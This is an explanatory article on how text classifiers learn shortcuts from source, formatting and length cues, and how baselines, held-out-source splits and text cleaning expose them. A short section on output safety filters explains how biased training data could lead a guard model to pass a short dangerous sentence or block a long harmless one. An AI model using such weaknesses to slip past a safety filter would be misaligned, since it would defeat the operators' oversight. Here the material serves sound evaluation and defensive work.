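# Keeping text classifiers from relying on source, formatting and length cues

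## What source and length cues are, and why classifiers learn them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, left-leaning or right-leaning, harmful or harmless. Developers train it on thousands of texts, each marked with its correct category, called the label. The classifier learns whatever features of those texts predict the label, including features unrelated to the label's meaning. If most of the left-leaning articles in a collection come from a handful of newspapers, the classifier can learn to recognise those newspapers instead of the articles' political leaning. If the fake stories in another collection are longer than the real ones, it can use word count. Classifiers that rely on such cues score very well on texts from their own collection but can fail badly on texts from elsewhere.

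### Training and scoring a classifier

The classifier first turns a text into a list of numbers. In simpler systems these are word counts; in most recent ones a neural network called an encoder computes them (much of this research uses the encoders BERT and RoBERTa). The classifier then converts the numbers into a probability for each category. During training, the algorithm computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection, often several times.

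Developers hold back some texts as a test set to check whether the classifier works on texts it wasn't trained on. Most use a random split, shuffling the collection and setting aside a share, commonly a fifth. Because the texts are shuffled regardless of source, articles from the same newspaper end up in both the training and test sets, and the test texts resemble the training texts in every respect, including accidental ones.

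The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier gets right. Precision and recall measure its two kinds of error separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has 100 messages, 40 of them harmful, and a classifier flags 50 messages, 30 of them harmful. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 30/50 or 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, 30/40 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.67, and it is high only when both are high. All of these scores depend on the probability threshold for flagging a message. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the mean of the precision values measured at each harmful message in a ranking from most to least suspicious, and it reaches 1 when every harmful message ranks above every harmless one.

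### Shortcuts and cues

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in the training data but does not reflect the task, and fails when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network passed a test with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels would all have fitted the training data, and nothing in that data showed that shape was the intended answer.

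Their review also describes a medical case similar to the problem with texts. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely from that hospital's usual rate.

A cue is the surface property that a shortcut relies on. A source cue is anything in a text that reveals who published or generated it, such as a newspaper's name in the first line or, less obviously, a publisher's habit of writing "per cent" as two words. A length cue is a difference in length between the classes, such as when the fake articles are a page long and the real ones are a paragraph.

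Formatting cues come from a text's layout or from technical text attached to it, such as message headers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) examined a classifier that distinguished posts in an atheism discussion group from posts in a Christianity group with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The classifier based its decisions partly on the word "Posting", which is part of the message header. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which are a source cue. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has an option to remove headers, signatures and quoted replies from the same collection of posts because they can make the problem "too easy".

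Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. An outlet's name is real evidence about an article's politics, and some systems use it on purpose. For example, *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used several prompts for GPT models, one of which listed outlets by their usual political leaning. The name becomes a problem when developers want the classifier to judge the article itself, but it judges the outlet instead and the test score doesn't show it.

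### How cues get into the data

Source cues enter a dataset most directly when each class is collected from different publishers. In the ISOT corpus, a standard collection for fake-news research, the real articles come from a single news agency and the fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged, so any feature that distinguishes the agency's articles from those sites' articles also distinguishes real from fake.

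Classifiers can also learn source cues because of how articles are labelled. Judging articles one at a time is slow and takes expertise, so many dataset builders use source-level labels, copying a monitoring organisation's rating of an outlet to every article the outlet published. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a *Daily Mail* report on a lawsuit by the politician Roy Moore. The report was accurate and similar to what highly rated outlets published the same day, but it was labelled "unreliable" because the *Daily Mail* was.

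How often such labels are wrong varies widely. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each with its own left, centre or right label, and found that only 1,080 (3.11%) differed from their outlet's label. For the Dutch dataset *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) classed three national newspapers as partisan based on their subscribers' political leanings, then asked readers about individual articles. Readers judged 25% to 29% of the articles in those papers partisan, against 24% in the largest paper classed as non-partisan, so the outlet's label was nearly useless for predicting the article's. However, the readers agreed with one another only weakly (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and even the most partisan paper was only mildly so. Both situations encourage a classifier to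 rely on the outlet. When outlet and article labels nearly always match, recognising the outlet is enough to predict almost every label. When they often differ but the builder copies the outlet's label to each article anyway, training still rewards the classifier for recognising the outlet.

Length differences between classes often come from how dataset builders collected each class. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, analysed a corpus of Urdu news whose real articles came from newspaper and television websites and whose fake ones came from fact-checking portals and social media. The real articles, many of them brief agency dispatches, averaged 35 words, and the fake ones averaged 117. Expert journalists had verified every article, but this did not prevent the length gap. A second Urdu corpus in the same study had roughly equal lengths in both classes, which suggests that the gap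 in the first came from how it was collected rather than from a general feature of fake news in Urdu.

Sometimes the classes really do differ in length. Language models tend to write longer answers than people do, as *Detecting the Machine* (2026) notes, so a detector of machine-written text can score well on length alone unless its developers match the lengths of the human and machine texts. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, met the problem while building an early warning for very costly insurance claims, whose files have a different length profile from those of ordinary claims. In such cases length is useful evidence up to a point, but a classifier that relies on it will misjudge a costly claim whose file has a length more typical of ordinary claims, whatever the file contains.

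### Why training favours the cue

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, represents a document d as a pair (s, c), where c is the content that bears on the question and s is the publisher's signature, meaning its style, formatting and editing habits. If y is the label, the mutual information I(s;y) measures how much knowing s reduces uncertainty about y. It is zero when the signature provides no information about the label, and one bit when the signature fully determines the label and the two labels are equally common. The problem arises when I(s;y) is much higher in the dataset than in use. Dataset builders raise it when they take the classes from separate publishers, but in use, true and false stories may share a house style, which lowers it.

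Training that only minimises error has no term that favours using c over s. Suppose two labels are equally common, and each outlet's own label matches 97% of its articles. The outlet's signature then carries about 0.81 of the one available bit of information about the label. A classifier with no information gives each label a probability of one half, for an average cross-entropy of 0.69 nats. One that recognises the outlet and gives its label a probability of 0.97 reduces the average to 0.135. The classifier can therefore achieve about four fifths of the possible improvement without using what the article argues, which leaves only the last fifth to gain from the content.

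The network first picks up whichever is easier to extract, the cue or the property it is meant to classify. A dateline or stock phrase recurs in the same words across thousands of articles, whereas political slant is worded differently on every topic. Length is even easier to extract. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) cites earlier findings that encoders' sentence vectors preserve length, and reports that standard training tends to exploit length wherever the classes differ in it. Geirhos and colleagues add two reasons from the training procedure. They say that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because the corrections become small when most predictions are nearly right, and that the usual optimisation methods are biased towards simple functions. More data of the same kind does not help, because the new articles repeat the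 same association.

An invented example shows how source cues can affect a test score. A collection holds 10,000 articles from 50 outlets, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and 3% of the articles differ from their outlet's label. A random split sets aside 2,000 articles for testing, so that every outlet appears in both the training and test sets. A model that only recognises outlets will classify about 1,940 of the 2,000 correctly, a score of 97%. A model that classifies articles by their arguments and scores 90% will be rejected by any developer who chooses between the two on test score alone.

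The first model has learned nothing about a fifty-first outlet. It may treat articles from that outlet as if they came from a known outlet they resemble, and it will then label nearly all of them correctly or nearly all of them incorrectly. Across many new outlets with no helpful resemblance to known ones, its accuracy will be no better than chance. Each new outlet may still have a consistent leaning, but the model never learned to link that outlet's signature to a label. A shortcut through the source can therefore fail because the association between source and label weakens, or because the sources are new even though the association holds.

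The example is only slightly exaggerated. On the articles that Baly and colleagues collected, a lookup table of outlets would have been right 96.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues showed that networks can learn such a table from the text alone. They shuffled the reliability labels among news sites, so that the labels no longer reflected reliability, and trained RoBERTa on the articles' titles and text. On a random split it scored 95.0%, compared with 96.9% with the true labels. It could only do well on the shuffled labels by memorising which site had which label. The network may have done the same with the true labels. The experiment doesn't prove that it did, but the 96.9% score is no evidence against it.

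### How researchers came to the problem

The idea took its present form in research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. Two groups trained classifiers on only the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, the best-known dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

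The cues came from the paid workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses. When asked for a contradiction, they often used words like "nobody" or "no", and when asked for a sentence that might or might not be true, they tended to add a purpose or a cause. Length also helped predict the label. Counting punctuation marks as words, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

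Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues grouped such findings from vision, language and other fields under the name shortcut learning. They noted that machine-learning researchers had already worked on the idea under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, and that animal psychologists called a similar phenomenon unintended cue learning. Later work moved from single words to subtler cues. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual register so that register correlated with the label. On a set of texts labelled for emotion, BERT scored 89% when that link held and 30% when it was reversed. They also tested Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, many times the size of BERT, and found that greater size did not ensure greater robustness.

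### Output safety filters

An output safety filter, also called a guard model, is a classifier that labels a language model's responses as harmful or harmless. A chatbot's operator places it between the model and the user to withhold any response that scores above a threshold. A false positive blocks a harmless answer, and a false negative lets a harmful one through. Developers train the filter on labelled responses. If the harmful ones come from a model without safety training and the harmless ones from an ordinary assistant, the two classes have different sources, each with its own stock phrases and layout. If the harmless class contains many refusals, it will have many short texts that open with an apology, while the harmful class contains mostly long numbered instructions. A developer may also save effort by marking every answer to a dangerous question as harmful. The label then depends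 on the question rather than the answer, much as a source-level label depends on the newspaper rather than the article. A filter that learned these cues could pass a single dangerous sentence because it is short, and block a bread recipe because it is long.

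## Measuring reliance with simple baselines and held-out sources

Before changing any text, developers can look for shortcuts like these by training one classifier on the suspected cue alone, training another on word counts, or testing the full classifier on publishers absent from its training data. The two baselines mainly provide information about the dataset, while the test on held-out publishers evaluates the classifier itself.

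### Cue-only baselines

A cue-only baseline is a classifier given only the suspected cue, such as the word count or the date. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) set out the steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The developer chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. A model trained on whole texts might fail on fragments simply because they look unfamiliar, so the developer has to train a new one.

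The score means little without the majority-class score, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. If 80% of the texts are harmless, a length-only classifier with 80% accuracy is no more accurate than labelling every text harmless. Developers can also use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from one class receives a higher score than a randomly chosen text from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the class proportions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) preferred AUC for this reason when they audited 14 benchmarks in *Judging by the Cover*. On two of them, their cue-only classifier's accuracy was high but roughly equal to the majority-class score.

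One classifier used six properties of an answer: the number of negations, whether it opened with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. TruthfulQA pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions, and the classifier distinguished them with 68.9% accuracy without using the question, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count. Negation is partly legitimate evidence there, because many of the questions concern popular misconceptions and a true answer often has to deny something. Length is harder to justify as evidence on HaluEval QA, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, and the six properties gave an AUC of 0.973. On the medical benchmark MedHallu, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.710 and all six properties gave 0.821, so a developer who tested only length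 would have underestimated the problem.

Some cue-only baselines need no training. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) describes a program that searches the first 1,500 characters of a court document for the possible label names and returns the longest one it finds. It scored 96% on one Dutch task, where the majority-class score was 50%. On a Polish task it scored 66%, and seven language models did only 1 to 7 points better. Metadata alone can also predict the label. Verma reached a perfect F1 on ISOT using only the subject field. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues found in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) that the date alone was suspiciously predictive in ISOT and several other datasets. For tweets, they used the first three digits of the ID number, which encode the time of posting.

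A high cue-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but the full classifier may not use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI and reached 70% accuracy with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They then took examples that a simple baseline got right and edited the context to change the correct label. The full model gave the new label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% of the time for the eighth. The model therefore used the context in most cases, although the hypothesis alone would often have been enough.

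A low baseline score doesn't rule out reliance on a cue, because a cue that is useless alone can be decisive in combination with another. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this in SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the pair revealed the label. They found a milder case in the original data. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, with 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong now classified correctly. Likewise, a length-only score near chance rules out length by itself, but not length combined with layout.

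Developers can also misread a simple baseline's score by comparing it with the full model's score instead of the majority-class score. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) classified diplomatic cables whose median length was 276 words if sensitive and 64 if not. The paper reports that a length-only baseline did substantially worse than the full models and concludes that length is not a reliable proxy, but it doesn't give the baseline's score. The best model scored 89%, and always guessing the majority class would score 52.4%, so a length-only classifier could fall well short of the best model and still far exceed 52.4%.

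### Bag-of-words baselines

A bag-of-words baseline counts the words in the whole text and ignores their order. Most studies weight the counts by TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of words that occur in many documents, and pass them to logistic regression. This model learns one weight per word and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The developer can then list the words with the largest weights and judge whether they are relevant to the task.

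Zhou and colleagues recommend looking at the simple model's top words together with the gap between its score and that of the best available model. On FakeNewsNet, a collection of articles that fact-checking websites had assessed, logistic regression on the titles alone scored about 78%, and a BERT-based model with both titles and articles scored 81%. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" were mostly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". The fact-checkers had mostly picked out clickbait about celebrities, so the classifier had learned what they tended to select. On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, the word-count model scored 86.91% and the published BERT-based models 86.44%. One of the word-count model's top words was "psbattle", which is a source cue because users of one Reddit forum put this tag at the start of their titles.

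Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset and flagged twelve datasets as suspiciously easy, including six of the nine paragraph datasets. In one flagged dataset, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician other than Trump was labeled "false". Verma instead limited the number of training articles. On ISOT, a word-count model trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached an F1 of 0.933, which would be surprising if the task required judging whether a story was true.

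A small gap doesn't always indicate a shortcut, since vocabulary is sometimes the right evidence. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained classifiers to predict an article's newspaper section, such as sport or politics. A model based on counts of short word and character sequences had a macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1 scores) of 0.812, compared with 0.847 for CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa. Sports articles use sports words, so this small gap is no cause for concern. The developer has to look at the simple model's heavily weighted words to distinguish this case from FakeNewsNet.

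Word counts also miss cues that are phrases. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) compared classifiers on UK employment tribunal claims with and without wording that gave away the outcome, such as "was unfairly dismissed". Most of the standard classifiers scored much higher on the claims with this wording. The exception was the single-word model, whose scores differed by only 0.01, probably because the words are uninformative individually. A developer who ran only that baseline would have missed a cue that the stronger models used.

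### Holding out whole sources

In a source-held-out split, the developer assigns whole publishers to either the training set or the test set, so no publisher's articles appear in both. Memorising each outlet's label therefore doesn't help a classifier on the test set. Zhou and colleagues ran the best-known demonstration on the 2018 edition of NELA, a collection of news articles with site-level reliability labels. They balanced the two classes, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and repeated the site split five times with different random assignments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five assignments in brackets.

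| Classifier and input | Random split | Unseen sites | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.45 | 67.18 (4.13) | 10.27 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.22 | 70.40 (4.28) | 14.82 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.94 | 80.36 (11.91) | 16.58 |

The classifier with the best random-split score lost the most accuracy, though it remained the most accurate. Its 80% accuracy on new sites is well above chance, so some of what it learned carries over. The shuffled-label experiment described earlier helps explain the drops. Even with titles alone, logistic regression scored 66.3% and RoBERTa 74.4% on labels that reflected only the site's identity.

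Zhou and colleagues also labeled each site by a vote over the predictions for its articles. RoBERTa then classified 87.8% of unseen sites correctly from titles alone and 85.1% from titles and article text. Adding the article text had raised accuracy by almost 12 points on the random split, but it did not help here. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 69.3%, because the unseen sites, unlike the articles, were not evenly split between the labels.

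Splitting by date is no substitute for holding out sources. When Verma trained on older ISOT articles and tested on newer ones, average precision fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. The same publishers appeared in both the training and test sets, and their house styles had hardly changed.

### What else changes with the source

The drop on unseen sources reflects more than shortcut use, because new publishers also bring new topics, different class proportions and sometimes a different understanding of the label. In the NELA experiment, the titles that RoBERTa classified correctly contained many sports words, and those it got wrong were mostly political. A held-out set with more politics would therefore have produced a larger drop, regardless of what the classifier had learned about outlets.

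Class proportions can account for most of a drop. Verma trained on some of ISOT's subject categories and tested on others, and F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. The share of fake articles in the test set had also fallen, from 46.1% to 11.9%. Let π be that share, R the recall, and q the fraction of real articles that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)q).

On the new categories R was 0.950, and the reported precision of 0.70 implies a q of about 0.055. With the same R and q but the original share of fake articles, precision would be 0.94. Verma tested this by discarding real articles until the original share was restored, and F1 rose to 0.9427. The changed proportions therefore accounted for nearly 14 of the 18 points lost. The rest was a real loss, since the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles in the new categories, compared with only 0.6% on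 the random split. Average precision also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.9475, but it tends to fall when the target class becomes rarer. The F1 at matched proportions is therefore a safer figure than the drop in average precision, which Verma attributes entirely to lost ability to rank the articles.

The same correction made a stronger model look worse. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.9993 on the random split but 0.689 on the new categories at matched proportions. Its validation score did not reveal this drop, since it was 0.9995 on held-back articles from the training categories.

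Repeated text can also inflate accuracy on a random split. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) tested a DistilBERT that sorts purchase records into categories, where the source is the supplier. Accuracy was 43.8% on a random split, 40.4% when identical item descriptions all went to the same side, and 32.6% with suppliers held out. On descriptions that did not occur in training, accuracy was 29.6% on the random split and 22.4% with suppliers held out, so a loss of about seven points remains without repeated descriptions. The study also tracks the majority-class score across splits. This baseline ignores the text and cannot benefit from repetition, so any change in its score must come from changed class proportions.

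Sobhy's French classifier shows how a label's meaning can change between outlets. It was trained on 13 outlets, and its macro-F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.799 when it was tested on four others. Memorising outlets would have helped little, because each article had its own label. Sobhy took 72% of the labels from the section named in the article's web address and had a language model assign the rest from the headline and text. The classifier did worst on economics, where it correctly identified 51.7% of the unseen outlets' articles. A person who read 40 of those articles without knowing the outlet agreed with the newspaper's choice of section on only 55%. Much of that loss probably comes from editors filing the same kind of story under different headings.

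### Why the choice of outlets matters so much

In the NELA experiment, the same model scored above 90% or below 60% depending on which sites Zhou and colleagues held out, with a standard deviation of 11.91. Because a classifier tends to get nearly all of an unfamiliar outlet's articles right or nearly all of them wrong, the number of outlets matters more than the number of articles. A standard approximation for the effective sample size of grouped data is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of articles, m the number per outlet and ρ the correlation between errors within an outlet. With 2,000 test articles from ten outlets and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 20 articles, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points.

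Zhou and colleagues traced part of the variation to similarity between sites. For each test site they divided the distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. The ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best and 5.8 for the ten it classified worst, and three other distance measures showed the same pattern. However, they computed the distances from RoBERTa's own internal representation of the articles, which training had already arranged by predicted reliability, so part of the relationship comes from how they measured distance. They expect new unreliable sites to differ from old ones, which would put accuracy in practice towards the lower end of the range.

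Outlets differ in difficulty even when they are in the training data. Sobhy's macro-F1 ranged from 0.626 for TF1 Info to 0.906 for Ouest-France, both training outlets. If four different outlets had been held out, the five-point drop could easily have been three times as large, or absent.

### Held-out sources in recent studies

Baly and colleagues held out whole outlets in 2020, and researchers have since done the same with other kinds of group. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, separated rumours by event, because many near-identical posts about one event share a label. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) tested classifiers on whole datasets left out of their training. Existing classifiers did well on their own datasets but worse on the others. Larger training samples and adjusted settings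 lowered scores on the datasets used in training but raised them on those left out.

Some recent tests are still very small. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) reports that a BERT classifier of left and right slant scored a macro-F1 of 0.938 on the paper's own data and an F1 of 0.746 on 99 articles from two unseen outlets. The uncertainty estimate comes from dividing those 99 articles in five different ways, so it can't measure how much the result would change with two other outlets.

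Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, compared a random split with three others, using 3,219 English articles from propaganda sites and 1,004 from mainstream outlets. The source split put different outlets of both kinds in the training and test sets. The political split trained on mostly left-leaning mainstream outlets and tested on right-leaning ones, and the credibility split trained on highly rated mainstream outlets and tested on lower-rated ones. In these last two splits, they distributed the propaganda articles at random between the training and test sets, so a classifier that recognised the propaganda sites could still succeed.

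One study compared a small network based on fastText, a method that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, with a version that also received the article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques. Each table cell gives accuracy, then F1, in per cent.

| Split | Text only | Text and added features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.45 / 88.54 | 78.08 / 87.5 |
| Source | 20.54 / 0.0 | 79.45 / 88.37 |
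| Political | 79.45 / 88.54 | 69.86 / 81.66 |
| Credibility | 20.54 / 0.0 | 79.45 / 86.95 |

Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features make the classifier more robust, but their results don't support this. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, a program that labels every article propaganda has an accuracy of 79.45% and an F1 of 88.54%, and one that labels every article mainstream scores 20.54% and 0. The text-only model's scores match these exactly, so it had apparently learned nothing on any split, including the random one. The model with added features never beat the program that labels everything propaganda. Earlier TF-IDF and RoBERTa models had separated the same English articles with 98.5% and 99.7% accuracy, respectively. Testing those two on the new splits would have been far more informative, and reporting the majority-class scores would have exposed the problem.

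Wang, Vu and Singhal (2027), in *The Tag is the Signal*, ran a much larger test on 65,933 Telegram messages. They labelled messages by the ratings of the websites they linked to. A site's risk is R = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − f), where c and f run from 0 to 1 and grow as its credibility and factual-reporting ratings worsen. For example, a site with medium credibility (c = 0.5) and mixed factual reporting (f = 0.6) has a risk of 0.8. They labelled a message high-risk if its riskiest link scored 0.8 or more and low-risk if that link scored 0.3 or less, and dropped the rest.

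With such labels, the web address in a message practically determines its label. They therefore masked all web addresses before giving the text to any model, and used the site names only to assign labels and build the splits. Masking doesn't remove the wording that tends to accompany links to a particular site, so they also held out sources in two ways. Domain-disjoint splits kept all messages labelled through one website on the same side of the split, and channel-disjoint splits did the same for messages from one Telegram channel. They made 50 splits of each kind, choosing each from 2,048 random candidates for its balance in size and class proportions. Selecting for balance removes much of the distortion that affected Verma's raw F1. It also excludes unbalanced splits, so the standard deviations below probably understate how much results would vary across arbitrary new sources.

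Logistic regression on TF-IDF had a macro-F1 of 0.761 (standard deviation 0.016) with websites held out and 0.659 (0.025) with channels held out. Even with the addresses hidden and the websites separated, the classifier could evidently still use much of the channels' own vocabulary as a cue. The study's proposed method, Tag2Cred, replaces the words with a language model's tags for theme, type of claim, call to action and evidence. Its score fell less, from 0.821 with websites held out to 0.773 with channels held out. The study had no random split for comparison, so it is unknown how much unfamiliar sources lower the scores in total.

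They also had two people label 1,252 messages that contained no links, so these labels did not depend on the websites' ratings. With channels held out, TF-IDF scored 0.593 on these messages and Tag2Cred scored 0.912.

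## Removing outlet names, datelines and other source markers

When a publisher's name or standard opening line reveals the label, the obvious remedy is to delete it before training. Deletion is easy and works well against cues with a fixed wording, but much less well against house style, which is spread over hundreds of ordinary words. Verma's audit of ISOT shows the difference by scoring the same classifier after each deletion.

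### The steps, in order

Developers should start with the metadata, such as an article's subject, date, author and web address. Some programs join all the fields into one string before training, so the classifier treats them as part of the article. In ISOT, the real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews" and the fake ones have six others, so Verma could reach an F1 of 1.000 using only the subject field. Dates are also a risk, since 2,926 of the 23,481 fake articles fall outside the period that the real articles cover.

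The next step is to remove the text that a publisher adds to every article. An agency report opens with a dateline that gives the city and agency, such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)". Other articles carry a reporter's byline, an image credit, a copyright notice or links to related stories. Search patterns can find most of these. The boilerplate they miss usually repeats word for word, so developers can find it by listing the sentences that occur in many articles from the same outlet.

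Outlet names also occur in the running text, as in "the minister told Reuters on Tuesday". A removal list should include every form of the name, including abbreviations, web domains and social media handles. Matching on names can also delete ordinary words, such as "sun" and "independent", which are also the names of newspapers. Some articles are about an outlet, and a report on a newspaper's bankruptcy is hard to understand if the newspaper's name is removed.

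Sometimes the text contains the label itself. In *Headline-Based Indonesian Political Misinformation Classification*, Yudanto, Qonita and colleagues (2026) took false headlines from a fact-checking site and true ones from a news site. The fact-checkers mark false claims with the tag "salah" ("false"). The researchers deleted such tags, all punctuation, the fact-checkers' names and words typical of fact-checks, such as "viral", "akun" ("account") and "video". They also discarded the article bodies, because they suspected that source cues had contributed to the substantially higher scores on full articles. Their best classifier still labelled 90.25% of the headlines correctly. Each class came from a single publisher, so nobody can tell from this dataset how much of that score reflects remaining differences in the publishers' style.

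Developers should delete duplicates after cleaning and before splitting the data, because two copies of a report that differ only in their datelines become identical once the datelines are removed. When Verma left the duplicates in, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) had an exact copy in the training set. Most of the repeated texts in ISOT are fake articles (6,026, compared with 225 real ones). Verma matched only identical texts, so the true overlap is probably higher.

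### How cleaning can create a new cue

Developers can replace a name with a mask token, a placeholder such as OUTLET, instead of deleting it. This keeps the sentence grammatical and hides which outlet was named, but still shows that one was. In ISOT, the agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels an article real whenever the name is present would be right about 99.6% of the time, and it would work equally well if OUTLET replaced the name. A mask is harmless only if the classes contain the masked item about equally often. In the Telegram study, for example, every message with a website-based label contained at least one link, so the presence of a masked address could not separate the classes.

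Cleaning only one class is even riskier. Suppose a developer runs a script only on the agency's articles to strip datelines, because the others have none, and it also converts curly quotation marks to straight ones. Straight quotation marks then identify the agency. Every rule therefore has to run on both classes, even if it seems to concern only one.

Verma removed these markers and concludes that doing so introduces no new asymmetry, which is a little too optimistic. A rule that deletes "Reuters" changes nearly every real article and almost no fake ones, even when it runs on both. "Told Reuters on Tuesday" becomes "told on Tuesday", an odd phrase that few fake articles would contain. A model that counts words may gain little from such gaps, but an encoder that uses word order could learn them. Developers can check for this by retraining a bag-of-words baseline that includes short phrases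 on the cleaned text. If placeholders or broken phrases are among its strongest features, the cleaning has left a cue behind.

### What cleaning achieved on ISOT

Verma measured each step with logistic regression on TF-IDF-weighted words and word pairs. The classifier had only the title and body of each article, and all the scores below come from random splits.

| Changes to the text | F1 |
|---|---|
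| Neither source tag nor duplicates removed | 0.9935 |
| Source tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |
| Both removed, and the 100 strongest words deleted | 0.9600 |
| Both removed, and the 1,000 strongest words deleted | 0.9263 |

Removing the source tag and the duplicates lowered F1 by only 1.21 points, to 0.98. That nearly tripled the gap to a perfect score, so the classifier had benefited from them. Deciding whether a news story is true usually takes outside evidence, which this classifier didn't have, so 0.98 is still far too high to come from judging truth.

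The classifier instead relied most on words that reflect publishing habits. Those pointing to "real" come from newswire style, such as "said" for attributing statements, weekday names and the heading "factbox". Those pointing to "fake" come from web publishing, including "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images". A stricter filter would have caught the image credits, which are boilerplate, but it would not have helped much, since the last row of the table already excludes "featured", "image" and "getty", along with every word pair containing them.

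F1 falls so slowly because many words carry the same information. If 101 words each pointed to the correct class 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time, and a vote among 51 of them would still be right about 93% of the time. Real words are not independent, but removing many of them can still leave enough to identify the class. Other results from the audit agree with this. Reducing the vocabulary from 175,406 terms to 5,000 slightly raised F1, from 0.9800 to 0.9835, and titles alone gave 0.9265.

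Verma argues that no filter can fix this because ISOT has no publisher with both real and fake articles, so truth can't be separated from house style in the data. Fixing it would require collecting different data, such as retracted and sound articles from the same outlet.

### Testing the cleaned classifiers on other texts

The previous section's tests on unfamiliar subject categories used the cleaned articles, so they show how well the remaining cues work in those categories. The table compares Verma's best linear classifier with DistilBERT. "F1 in use" is the score at the classifier's normal threshold on the unaltered test set, and "matched F1" is the score after restoring the original share of fake articles.

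| Classifier and test | AUC | Average precision | F1 in use | Matched F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random split | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
| Linear, new categories | 0.9872 | 0.9475 | 0.8067 | 0.9427 |
| DistilBERT, random split | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |
| DistilBERT, new categories | 0.9654 | 0.8711 | 0.2592 | 0.6886 |

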